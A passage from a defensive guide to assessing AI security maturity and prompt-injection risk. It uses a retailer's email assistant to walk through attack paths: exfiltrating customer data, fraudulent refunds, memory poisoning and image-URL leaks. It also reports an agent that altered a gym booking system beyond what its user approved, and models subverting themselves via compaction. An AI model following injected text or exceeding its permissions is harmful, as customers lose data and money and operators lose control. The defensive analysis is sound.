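| 2 | All Level 2 activities in place | Reactive, policy emerging | Repeatable | Policy-defined, with human approval of high-impact decisions |
| 3 | All activities in place | Defined, risk-informed | Defined | Integrated, continuous oversight |
| 4 | Not a level | Managed, integrated | Capable | A further level, by Cycode's count |
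| 5 | Not a level | Optimizing, adaptive | Efficient | Not a level |

The scales differ most at Level 1. A company earns Level 1 on AIMA by answering "yes" to every question at that level, and it can add a plus sign if it also meets some of the criteria for Level 2. On the Cloud Security Alliance's scale, every company starts at Level 1, and the Alliance wrote no objectives for that level because there is nothing to measure.

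The Alliance expects different parts of a programme to reach different levels, so a single figure for the whole company leaves out most of the result. A useful claim includes the model, version, category and date, such as "AISMM version 1.0, Application Security, Level 3, assessed in September 2026".

The publishers advise customers against demanding Level 5. The Cloud Security Alliance considers Levels 3 to 4 reasonable for many enterprises across the foundational and structural categories, with higher targets only where their use of AI calls for them. Cochran recommends Stage 2 for a company that uses only basic AI features in bought software, and Stage 3 or above for most companies that process regulated data or offer AI to customers.

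### What counts as evidence

AIMA has two assessment styles. In the lightweight style, the assessor answers yes-or-no questions from interviews and documents, with little checking. In the detailed style, the assessor looks for proof that an activity takes place and collects figures on how well it works. If a company says it regularly assesses the risks of its models, a lightweight assessor would accept the policy that requires the assessments, but a detailed assessor would read several finished ones and interview the people who wrote them. Both styles give a level on the same scale, so the assessor has to report the style next to the score.

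SANS tells companies to score themselves no higher than 2 out of 5 on a question if they can describe the practice but can't point to a document, policy or metric. The cap is sensible because an assessor shouldn't give credit for something nobody can show. In its launch announcement, the SANS Institute (2026) also argues that a 30-person company with a documented Stage 2 has stronger security than an enterprise claiming Stage 3 without documents. The small company's score is more believable, but that doesn't make its security stronger, since the enterprise may have better defences and poor records of them.

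The Cloud Security Alliance publishes a companion document to the AISMM that lists the evidence for every objective, such as logs, configurations, registry entries and training records. It also explains why meeting each objective suggests that an organisation has reached that level of maturity more broadly. Assessors need this explanation because the Alliance allows organisations to substitute their own objectives if they represent the same level. Two companies could both report Level 3 after measuring different things, so each should list its substitutions.

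Mogull (2026) reports in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* that the categories and level definitions drew more than 600 public comments, but that the control objectives were new when the model came out and had not yet been through public review. Mogull describes version 1.0 as a starting point and expects users to find objectives that are ambiguous, too strict or too lax. An assessor who thinks an objective sets the wrong standard may well be right, and should record the disagreement instead of adjusting the score without explanation.

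The OWASP adoption model depends on an accurate list of agents, which many companies lack. According to Cycode, OWASP treats the classification as several quarters of work. Cycode also cites survey figures in which 90% of organizations claimed visibility of their AI use, while 59% confirmed or suspected that they had unapproved AI. Cycode sells tools that produce such inventories, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, if the same organizations answered both questions, at least 49% must have given both answers. A self-assessment that relies on a mistaken claim of visibility will contain the same mistake.

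Cycode is a vendor, but its practical suggestion is good. For each statement in a level, the assessor writes down the artefact that would prove it and the person who could produce that artefact within one working day. If no artefact exists, the statement stays unscored.

An artefact may prove only that an activity took place. A red-team report, written by testers who act as attackers, is evidence of adversarial testing whether the attacks worked 2% or 90% of the time. The assessor has to read the report as well as confirm that it exists.

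### Criteria for prompt injection and varying output

SANS deals with prompt injection most directly, in a question about how rigorously an organisation tests its AI systems against this and other attacks. An organisation scores 2 if its AI systems are "in scope for standard pentests, but not deeply tested". It scores 3 if it does basic imitation of attackers and matches its defences to techniques in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. A score of 4 requires a dedicated red team for AI and automated attacks in the build process, and a 5 requires continuous testing and automatic detection of new techniques.

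This is a reasonable order for building up a testing programme. But a team can reach 3 by replaying published attacks, and Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that models may resist familiar attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones. None of the fifteen questions covers how often an attack succeeded or how many times the testers repeated it.

Another SANS question covers secure development, and "real-time prompt injection detection" is one of its requirements for a 4. A detector makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't limit the damage from an attack it misses. Limits on damage earn credit under a separate question about agents' credentials, where a 3 requires every agent to have a distinct identity, restricted access and a named human owner. A company that buys a detector but leaves its agents with broad permissions could do well on the first question and badly on the second,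 so an assessor should read the two scores together.

The Cloud Security Alliance spreads the subject over several categories. Application Security covers system prompt structure, input and output validation, tool restrictions and human approval. Incident Response includes "playbooks for prompt injection, agent compromise, model abuse" and data leaks through AI. Model Security is the most relevant to varying output because it covers pinning model versions and monitoring model behaviour. Pinning a version prevents silent updates but does not remove the other causes of variation.

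Variation is one of the problems AIMA starts from. SecurityCareers.help lists "non-deterministic behavior and opaque decision logic" among the reasons traditional security models fall short. Both variation and prompt injection fit naturally in AIMA's Verification domain, which consists of security testing, requirement-based testing and architecture assessment. SAMM has the same three practices, and its requirement for a pass or a fail needs the same adjustment here. An assessor using AIMA should decide before scoring which question an injection test will count towards. Otherwise, a company may get credit for security testing that never included an injection test.

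The relevant criteria in the OWASP adoption model concern the supervision of running agents. At Level 1, an organisation red-teams occasionally but does not monitor continuously. At Level 3, "real-time dashboards track drift/anomalies", and staff can pause an agent with a kill switch. These controls would help with an agent whose behaviour changes after an update. They are less likely to help when an injected instruction makes the agent send a single email, because the email may have left before anybody looks at the dashboard.

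SANS also separates security incidents, such as prompt injection, from reliability incidents, such as invented facts, and assigns them to different departments. This division makes sense, but at first nobody may know which kind of incident has occurred. If the CV-screening system advances a candidate it rejected the day before, the cause might be a hidden sentence in the CV or ordinary sampling. Both teams would need the same record of the full input, and one of them has to investigate before either can decline the case.

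The Cloud Security Alliance permits modified objectives, so an assessor can fill the gap on repeated tests without inventing a new maturity model. For the recruiter, a suitable objective would be: "Before each release, testers run an agreed set of injection attacks against the CV-screening system, repeat each attack a stated number of times, and compare the success rate with a limit signed by the system's owner." The evidence would be the test log, the signed limit and at least one release that the team delayed because it exceeded the limit. If no release has ever exceeded the limit, the assessor should ask who wrote the attacks, because they may be too easy.

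### Catalogues and standards without levels

A control catalogue lists what a system or organisation should have in place, whereas a maturity model grades how far it has progressed. The Cloud Security Alliance illustrates the difference with a Level 2 objective from its own model, "manual reconciliation across three sources". An organisation that compares three lists by hand has a repeatable process, so the objective helps to separate Level 2 from Level 3. It would not belong in a control catalogue, because organisations should eventually replace manual comparison with a better method.

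The Alliance's catalogue is the AI Controls Matrix (AICM). Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, reports that the current version has 247 control objectives in 18 domains and a 320-question questionnaire that suppliers can fill in. The AISMM is much smaller, with one to three objectives in each of twelve categories at each of Levels 2 to 5, or 48 to 144 in total. The Alliance chose these objectives as indicators of maturity and refers readers to the AICM for full coverage.

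Companies can publish their answers to the questionnaire in the Alliance's STAR registry. "STAR for AI Level 1" means the company assessed itself, and "Level 2" means a third party audited it. These aren't maturity levels, though a sales presentation could easily give that impression.

Control AIS-15 in the AICM shows how hard it is to write a catalogue of controls for language models. It requires mechanisms that enable the model to "clearly distinguish user-provided input instructions from data and system instructions". Taken literally, this requires a boundary between instructions and data that current models don't have. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) is more modest in practice. It directs auditors to look for delimiter tokens, JSON or XML formatting and separate message roles, and then test them with attacks, such as imitation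 delimiters or instruction-like text in data fields.

AIS-15 is most useful when auditors treat it as a measure that makes attacks less likely and report how often the test attacks succeeded. If they only reviewed the design, they would pass almost any application with a chat template, and if they insisted on the literal wording, they would have to fail every application built on a current model. The same guidelines have other controls for limiting the harm. For AIS-11, auditors check that technical barriers, such as isolation or a filter in front of other software, keep an agent within its permitted actions. AIS-13 covers the isolation of tools and plugins. If a company passes AIS-15 but fails those two, its injection risk is largely unmanaged.

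OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), now at version 1.0, is another option for examining a single system. OWASP describes the standard's controls as testable and presents AISVS as a more detailed companion to its lists of top risks. AISVS suits an assessor with access to the application and a few weeks to examine it.

The European standards body ETSI sets minimum requirements in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), first published in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. It has 13 principles and 72 more specific provisions covering a system's life from design to retirement, according to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*. In December 2025 ETSI issued a successor, EN 304 223, as a full European Standard, meaning that national standards organisations had formally reviewed and approved it (CADE,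 2026). The risks it covers include indirect prompt injection, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. Buyers who still cite TS 104 223 in contracts should cite EN 304 223 instead.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two relevant projects, and neither produces maturity levels. The first is the Cyber AI Profile. A profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to the needs of a particular community, and this one covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST accepted comments on a preliminary draft, numbered IR 8596, until 30 January 2026 and planned a fuller public draft for later that year. It held three working sessions on the text in April and May. In August, the publication page for *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1*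 (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) still listed IR 8596 as a draft. The project page is now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence", and gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". A search for the document may need both names.

NIST's second project adapts SP 800-53, the agency's general catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. NIST calls the results control overlays, or COSAiS. They will mostly help organisations that already use SP 800-53, such as US government agencies and their suppliers. Adversa AI's *Towards Secure AI Week 32* (2025) reports that in August 2025 NIST was collecting feedback and aiming for a first public draft early in the fiscal year beginning that October. An assessor who cites an overlay or the profile should give its date and draft status, because a requirement in a draft may disappear from the final text.

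ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. Organisations can seek certification against it. The standard covers more than security, and a certificate shows that the management system met its requirements but does not assign a maturity level.

Bregkou found full counterparts in ISO/IEC 42001 for 145 (59%) of the 247 AICM objectives, partial counterparts for 97 and none for five. The mapping shows only that the two documents address the same subjects, so a supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not necessarily cover 59% of the AICM. An auditor still has to check whether the supplier has put any particular control in place.

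### Choosing by question, system and evidence

Choosing a maturity model is much easier once somebody has written down who will use the result and what they will decide. The question "How mature is our AI security?" is too vague to help. An assessment meant to decide whether an agent should send email to applicants will differ from one meant to decide where next year's security budget should go.

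| Question | Starting point | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Is our security programme keeping up with our use of AI? | Cloud Security Alliance AISMM | The programme, category by category |
| Where do we stand, including our own use of AI in defence? | SANS model | The programme, in three pillars |
| How should our SAMM practices change for AI? | AIMA | Practices within a chosen scope |
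| Can we oversee the agents we are running? | OWASP adoption model | Each agent workflow and its governance |
| Is this product secure enough to buy or release? | AISVS or AICM, with attacks on the product | One system |
| Does a supplier meet a recognised baseline? | EN 304 223 or ISO/IEC 42001 | Conformity with that standard |

The assessor needs to know who runs the model, who built the application and whether the model can act through tools. The AISMM labels each objective with one or more of three deployment types: a model on the organisation's own infrastructure, a model managed by a cloud provider, and a model or AI feature bought directly from its supplier. A recruiter that buys access to a hosted model can skip objectives that apply only to self-hosted models. The risk and provider category matters more to it, because it depends on the provider to announce updates.

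If the system can act, the OWASP adoption model applies alongside the company's programme model. When an agent and its oversight don't match, the company has to strengthen the controls or cut the agent's permissions. SANS adds an earlier check, which Cochran calls the Principle of Least Agency. Before deciding what an agent may access, the organisation has to confirm that the task needs an agent, and CV scoring usually doesn't need one.

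Before committing to a detailed assessment, the assessor can pick three criteria from the level the company hopes to reach and ask for the artefacts. If the company produces them within a day or two, a detailed assessment is feasible. If it produces policies but no test logs, the assessor should either wait or carry out a lightweight assessment and label it as one. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests starting with a 30-minute self-assessment when using the AISMM. This is enough to show where to look next, but nobody should send the result to a customer.

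A buyer assessing a single product can't check much of it against the AISVS without being able to attack it, read its tool definitions or see its test results. Without that access, the best available option may be the supplier's AICM questionnaire, any third-party audit, and a contract clause that allows testing later. The buyer should then record that the product's resistance to prompt injection is unknown.

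An assessment needs a written scope statement that gives the maturity model and its version, the business units and systems included, the assessment style, any substituted objectives and the date. It should also list the systems from which the assessor took evidence. This list is often the most useful item, because the score for a programme with thirty AI systems may rest on evidence from only the two that its best team built.

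Some companies will need more than one document. Suppose the recruiter's board wants to plan a budget and a large client wants to know whether applicants can manipulate the rankings. The AISMM would serve the board, but its result would be of little use to the client, which needs an examination of the screening system.

### Using a programme score for one system

Suppose the recruiter also runs a customer chatbot built on a language model. A dedicated red team attacks the chatbot on every build, and the company's documents satisfy the other SANS criteria for a 4 on adversarial testing. Nobody has ever run an injection test on the CV-screening system. Sales staff tell the client about the score of 4, and the client concludes that somebody has tried to manipulate the rankings and failed.

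The score is accurate, but it describes the company's testing programme, not the CV-screening system. The Cloud Security Alliance says that meeting one of its objectives indicates that an organisation is probably at or near a level, "not definitively there". The client is inferring the security of a product that the assessor may not have sampled, and meeting an objective is even weaker evidence of that.

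Some programme controls do protect every system. The AISMM's organisation management category includes shared security services for AI deployments. A company might, for example, route all model traffic through one gateway that logs each request and blocks unapproved tools. Evidence about the gateway then also applies to the CV-screening system, provided that system uses it. The assessor can check this by submitting a test CV and looking for the request in the gateway's log. The assessor still needs to examine the system itself, though less extensively, because the gateway may allow a tool that an attacker needs.

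The assessment should list the programme's maturity level and the system's test result on separate lines. For the recruiter, these might read "AISMM Application Security: Level 3, detailed assessment, evidence from the chatbot" and "CV-screening system: not tested for indirect prompt injection". The client can then ask for the missing test.

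## Mapping where untrusted text meets privileges

Before anyone can properly test a system for injection, someone has to work out which text an outsider can put in front of the model and what the model can do after reading it. The CV-screening system has little to map because it only produces a score. There is more to map in an online retailer's email assistant, which reads email from anyone, looks up the sender's account, sends replies and issues refunds of up to £200.

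The assessor maps it in five steps:

1. Find every system that uses a language model, including those nobody approved.
2. List every source of text that enters each model's context window.
3. Record who can write to each source.
4. List every tool, credential and output channel.
5. Trace each path from an untrusted writer to a harmful action.

### Systems nobody approved

Employees often start using AI tools without telling the security team, which is called shadow AI. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) found that 68% of surveyed organisations claimed high visibility into their agents, yet 82% had discovered at least one unknown agent or workflow in the previous year. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that the 418 respondents most often found them in internal automation and scripting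 environments (51%) and on LLM platforms with custom tools (47%).

Confidence is a poor guide to security in other surveys too. The software company AvePoint surveyed 750 business leaders. Among those "very confident" of preventing unauthorised AI access to data, 72% had suffered such an incident within a year, as had 62% of the "extremely confident", according to IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents*. Vendors paid for both surveys, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but assessors should still verify confident interview answers.

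An assessor looking for AI agents should start with the cloud services where staff build and connect them, rather than the company's own network. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) describes data that the vendor Nudge Security collected from its customers. Among customers with any agents, the median organisation had seven, and more than half had agents on two or more platforms. Staff build them inside project trackers, customer databases and automation services such as Zapier. Many connect through an OAuth grant, the permission an employee creates by clicking "allow" so that one online service can use their account on another. Data then moves directly between the two cloud services, where network monitoring can't detect it. The assessor therefore needs the agent list from each platform's administration page and the list of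 OAuth grants from the company's email and file services.

These agents often run on the credentials of whoever built them. Suppose a returns clerk at the retailer has made a small agent that sorts the same inbox as the official assistant. The new agent uses the clerk's account, and the clerk may refund up to £1,000. A stranger's email now reaches both models, but the £200 limit applies only to the official assistant.

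OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends recording each system's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The clerk's agent is a good reason to also record whose credentials the system runs on.

### Text that enters the context window, and who can write it

The most reliable way to list the sources is to read the complete input the model received in several real conversations and identify where each passage came from. For the retailer's assistant, the logged input is likely to contain much more than the email and account record that a developer's diagram would probably include.

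**Stored memory** carries text from one conversation into later ones. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attack in which crafted text entered the long-term memory of Google's Gemini and influenced its answers weeks later. If the retailer's assistant saves a note after each conversation, a stranger can write to that memory by emailing text that the assistant includes in its note. The stranger is the writer to record, even though the assistant typed the note.

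**Summaries of the conversation so far** are a shorter-lived form of memory. When an agent is running out of room in its context window, it summarises what came before and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Any injected text that survives in the summary loses the label that marked it as an email. The model can also cause the problem itself. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* describes OpenAI's discovery that some models in training had subverted themselves through their own compaction prompts.

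**Tool descriptions** enter the context window before the model calls a tool, because it needs them to choose one. A developer at another company may have written them. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries warn of misleading descriptions and find that agents more often choose tools with persuasive ones. Tools can also return instructions along with their results.

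**File metadata** includes names, titles and other properties that readers seldom look at. A customer can attach a photograph of a torn coat and name the file "inspected by warehouse, refund approved". If the software that prepares attachments passes file names to the model, those names belong on the map regardless of what the files contain.

**The output of another model** is easy to mistake for the company's own text. The retailer might translate French emails with a second model before the assistant reads them. The translation comes from an internal service, but its content still comes from a stranger. The same is true of a summary, a classification with a written reason, or a message from another agent.

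The writer column should name people rather than a location like "customer database", because customers may fill in some of that database's fields, such as the delivery instructions. A useful test is to ask who could change the text without approval from anyone at the retailer. In an email thread, the sender can fabricate even the earlier messages quoted at the bottom.

### Tools, credentials and ways out

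A list of tools is easier to produce than a map, but it doesn't show where untrusted text enters the system. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) defines ten dangerous combinations of capabilities for agent skills, which are packages that extend what an agent can do. Its automatic check can find a skill that reads private files alongside one that sends data out. It can't find exposure to untrusted text, because that depends on where the agent runs and what people send it.

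The assessor reads each tool's definition to learn which values the model fills in. The retailer's developers describe one tool as looking up "the sender's account", but in its definition the model supplies the email address, and no code compares that address with the sender's. The model also fills in the recipient field of the reply tool.

Credentials need a separate check because they often permit more than the tools appear to. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an email assistant with write access to any inbox. Credentials can also leak between agents, as in Sotiropoulos's example of a programming assistant whose powerful GitHub token reaches a less privileged agent during a handover. An attacker can then ask the second agent to make a private code repository public or delete it.

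Output channels include anything that can carry information to an outsider, such as email. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that links and images can also do this. An injected instruction can tell the model to insert an image whose web address ends with a customer's postcode. When a program loads the image, its request sends the postcode to the attacker's server. Even if the retailer has staff approve each draft, the leak could happen when a clerk opens the draft, before approving it.

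An agent can also leak data through another agent. The security company PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel text on a web page read by Antigravity, Google's programming tool. According to Willison in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the model collected credentials and code, then had a second agent send them to a malicious site through its browser.

### The retailer's map

| Part of the system | Who can write to it, or what it can do |
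|---|---|
| Input: email text, quoted thread, attachments and file names | Anyone |
| Input: account record | Retailer's staff; customers write their own name and delivery instructions |
| Input: saved notes | The assistant, from emails that anyone may have written |
| Input: returns policy | Retailer's staff |
| Input: tool descriptions | Retailer's developers and the helpdesk supplier |
| Action: look up an account | Reads any customer's name, home address and orders |
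| Action: send a reply | Sends any text to any address from the retailer's own domain |
| Action: issue a refund | Pays up to £200 to the card used for the order, with no limit on the number of refunds |
| Action: save a note | Adds text that later conversations will include |

To trace a path, the assessor starts with a writer the retailer has no reason to trust and follows that writer's text through the model to an action. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) labels a tool call a source if its output may carry an attacker's data into the context, and a sink if its input can then do damage. A path can span several tools or conversations. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) includes an attack in which one tool server puts data in its output and another sends it out in an authorised request, though each server looks harmless when examined alone.

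Four paths on the retailer's map deserve attention. In the first, a stranger tells the assistant by email to merge some duplicate accounts, lists twenty other customers' email addresses, and asks for the details in the reply. The model looks up each customer, and every lookup succeeds because the assistant's credential can read all accounts. The stranger receives all twenty customers' home addresses and order histories in the reply.

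The second path leads to the refund tool. An attacker buys a £180 coat, keeps it, and sends a fake warehouse email confirming its return. It makes little difference to the map whether the assistant follows an instruction or acts on a false claim, since both lead to a refund by the same route.

The third path takes longer. A customer sends an email that gets the assistant to save a false note saying a manager has pre-approved their refunds. A week later, the customer sends an ordinary complaint and receives the money. On the fourth path, the assistant sends other customers a phishing message from the retailer's genuine address.

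OpenAI suggests comparing such outcomes by their "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing an agent can finish before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. By that measure the first path is the worst. One successful email can expose many customers, the sender needs no account, and the retailer can't recall the information. Refund fraud is capped at £200 a time, and the attacker has to leave behind a payment card and a delivery address. A retailer of expensive goods with few customers might want to lower the refund cap first, but for most retailers the disclosure would be far harder to put right.

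### Three rules for dangerous combinations

Tracing every path takes time, so practitioners have proposed quicker rules for spotting risks. The three best known lead to different conclusions about the same assistant.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can steal the private data from an agent that has all three. Willison's example is a GitHub tool server that could read both private repositories and public issues, which anyone can write, and could publish data through pull requests (proposed code changes). Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the agent's ability to send data out. Users who combine tools from different suppliers don't get this protection, so Willison advises them to avoid the combination entirely.

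The retailer's assistant has all three ingredients of the trifecta, so the rule correctly identifies the worst path. But the rule covers only data theft. If the retailer changes the reply code so that an account's details can go only to the address registered on that account, this removes the route for stealing data and the assistant passes, even though the coat buyer can still collect £180.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other harms. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

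- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three has to work under supervision, such as human approval, or start a new session with an empty context window. Meta's example is an email assistant much like the retailer's. Its developers could restrict it to trustworthy senders (removing A), keep it away from real data (removing B), or allow new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (removing C). An agent may also switch configuration during a session, for example by browsing the web first, then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The retailer's assistant can't easily do this, because its job is to read a stranger's email, then open private data, then send something.

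A refund changes state, so the Rule of Two covers the coat buyer's case, but how well depends on what B means. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) objects that Meta's diagram marked the overlap of A and C as "safe", although untrusted input that can trigger changes may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any system that matters to the user's security, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading is the one to use. If the retailer removed the account lookup but left refunds on, an assessor who reads B as "private data" would pass the assistant, while one who follows Ayzenberg would count the payment system and fail it.

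Under the privilege-drop rule that David C relays, a model that is reading untrusted text should be able to do only what whoever wrote the text could do without it. A stranger can't search the retailer's accounts or approve refunds, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do either while the stranger's email is in its context window. Unlike the other two rules, this one can be used to work out which tools to remove. It is also the most restrictive. A stranger can't send email from the retailer's domain either, so under a strict reading the assistant could only write drafts. A looser reading seems sensible, in which the assistant can reply only to the sender and only with public information.

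When the context window holds text from several parties, the model should keep only the privileges that all of them share. This limit also has to apply whenever the text is saved and reused. If the assistant saves a note from a stranger's email and reads it the next day while helping a manager, it should not regain the manager's privileges just because the email is no longer in the context window. Keeping track of this is hard enough that *Ghost in the Agent* has a benchmark for it, with 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. In some scenarios, an attacker's influence carries across sessions or between agents.

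| Version of the retailer's assistant | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Privilege drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | Fails, for data theft only | Fails | Fails on lookups and refunds |
| Account details go only to the registered address | Passes | Fails, because of refunds | Fails on lookups and refunds |
| No account lookup, refunds still on | Passes | Depends on the reading of B | Fails on refunds |
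| Staff approve every reply and refund | Passes if drafts can't load images or links | Passes | Fails on lookups of other customers |
| A signed-in customer cancels their own order by chat | Passes | Fails if the customer's messages count as untrustworthy | Passes |

The Rule of Two and the privilege-drop rule differ most in the last two rows. In the fourth, the Rule of Two accepts human approval, which Meta itself acknowledges can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. A clerk with 300 drafts to approve may not notice a stranger's address among them. The privilege-drop rule is rightly stricter here. In the fifth, the Rule of Two can require supervision for something the customer could do alone with one click on the website. The privilege-drop rule allows it, as long as no other party's text, such as a product review, is in the same context window.

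The privilege-drop rule gives the best answers for the retailer, but it needs a finished writer column and a decision about what each writer may do. The Rule of Two can be applied earlier, to a rough sketch of the design. The trifecta is the easiest to explain to staff who are about to connect an inbox to a new tool. Developers who find a failing combination can often redesign the system to remove the path, for example by having ordinary code choose which account to open.

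None of the three covers harm that involves no untrusted writer. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The user had asked for a booking but had not approved those actions. The retailer's assistant could similarly refund the wrong order because two customers have the same name. Meta says the Rule of Two does not address agents' mistakes, so the assessor should go through the action column again and ask what each tool could do by accident.

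### Signs of an incomplete map

A first map nearly always has gaps. The clearest sign of one is a passage in the model's logged input that matches no row in the table. The assessor can also check for data stores missing from the map by planting a harmless, distinctive phrase in one source, such as the delivery instructions on a test account, and searching the logs for it. If the phrase appears the next day in a different customer's conversation, the system is saving text somewhere the map doesn't include.

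Comparing the map with the credentials reveals other gaps. If the assistant's payment credential can also change a customer's card details, but the table doesn't list that action, either the credential is too broad or somebody left a tool out of the table. A map can also go out of date even if nobody at the retailer changes the assistant. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write action to a connector that can currently only read.

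An inventory that lists only approved systems is probably incomplete, because many organisations find unapproved ones when they look. Retired projects are a likely source. The Paypers reports that only 21% of the surveyed organisations had a formal process for retiring agents, so many old agents probably still have working credentials.

Unapproved agents are hard to recognise in ordinary logs because, as Help Net Security explains, the entries show the employee whose access the agent used. The time of an entry may be a better clue than the name. If a returns clerk's account issues forty refunds between three and four in the morning, the assessor should ask the clerk whether an agent has been using it.

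## Judging controls that depend on the model's behaviour

In response to a map like the retailer's, suppliers commonly offer a model trained to ignore commands in emails or a filter that catches the commands before they reach the model. Both are model-level controls, so they work only as long as a model behaves as intended. The evidence for them has to come from tests, and its value depends on how hard the testers tried to beat the control and whether they counted the legitimate customers it blocked.

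### Training a model to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, the setting with full control of the machine. The remedy it proposes is to train the model to defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict. OpenAI's order of privilege now runs from system to developer to user to tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as a shrinking set of acceptable responses:

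B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if the two sets overlap; otherwise B_i = B_{i−1}

B_0 contains every possible response, and C_i contains the responses that satisfy the i-th role, starting from the top. Suppose the retailer's system message forbids disclosing one customer's details to another, and an email, which arrives as a tool result, asks for twenty customers' addresses. No response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the email's request. A second email asks the assistant to save a note that a manager has approved the sender's refunds. If no higher-ranked message restricts notes, some responses satisfy both the email and the higher-ranked messages, so the rule, read literally, allows the request. The assessor should therefore check that the system message denies emails any authority, instead of listing a few forbidden requests.

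Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as keeping a PIN secret. For each task, a second model wrote a lower-ranked message that conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, tried it on GPT-5-Mini, and revised it within a fixed number of attempts. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward when its answer still obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. The researchers also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these requests out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. If a supplier published only the robustness figure, the model trained without these requests would look better, even though it needlessly refuses more often.

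The ranking also depends on the application. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes a model give more weight to text that software has tagged as privileged. If the retailer's developers paste emails into the user message, a stranger's words get the same rank as the user's. The assessor therefore needs the logged input to check which role each untrusted source on the map is given. The assessor also needs refusal tests and adaptive attack results for the exact model version in use.

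### Marking outside text

Microsoft's Spotlighting marks external text in the prompt, for instance with special tokens on either side, and tells the model to process that text without following any instructions in it. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the external text. Neither requires access to the model's weights, so the retailer could add both itself.

An attacker can imitate the marks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Spotlighting on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. When the attack text told the model to ignore its previous instructions, Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from 25% to 17%. When the text forged chat markers, the rate fell only from 46.2% to 45.7%. Useful evidence for this kind of control therefore compares the same system with the marking on and off, using attacks that include imitation marks.

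StruQ and SecAlign train a model on prompts that contain injected instructions. Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a complaint that ends with an order to print "HACKED". StruQ trains the model to produce the summary it would have written without that order. SecAlign uses two answers to the same prompt, one that summarises and one that obeys the order, and makes the first more likely relative to the second. According to He and colleagues, both use training attacks written by hand or from templates. An assessor should ask for the list of training attacks and check that the test used different ones.

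*ASIDE* (2025) changes the model's architecture so that instructions and data have different internal representations. In an ordinary model, the word "refund" starts out as the same list of numbers whether it comes from the system message or an email. Guo and colleagues describe a related method, which learns a list of numbers for each role and adds it to every token in that role. Either approach gives the model a steadier signal of where text came from than a tag at the start of a block, provided the application labels the text correctly. Training still determines what the model does with the signal. Customers of a hosted model can't make this change themselves, so most buyers will need to ask the provider about it.

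### Detection classifiers

A detection classifier is usually a small, separate model that labels text as safe or suspicious before the main model reads it. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector were all trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

Two other detectors rely on a secret. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a hidden word and ignore the text under inspection, then flags the text if the model fails to repeat the word. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the tool outputs. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON concludes that the tool outputs caused it, rather than the user's request.

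When attacks are rare, even a classifier with a low false alarm rate can block more honest messages than attacks. Suppose the retailer gets 10,000 emails a day, ten of them attacks, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of honest messages. It will block about 100 genuine complaints a day to catch at most ten attacks. The assessor should ask for the false alarm rate on the retailer's own email, and find out who reads the blocked messages and which inputs pass through the classifier. A classifier that reads only the body of an email will miss file names and saved notes.

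### A measure of separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure whether a model treats the same sentence differently as an instruction and as data. They write the model as a function g with two inputs, instructions first and data second. Given a task s, a document d and a short extra request x, which they call a probe, the separation score is:

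sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

The first term inside D is the distribution of the model's answers when the probe is in the document, and the second is the distribution when it is in the instructions. D measures how much the two differ, and E averages over many examples. A model that merely joins its two inputs into one text would give the same answers both times and score zero.

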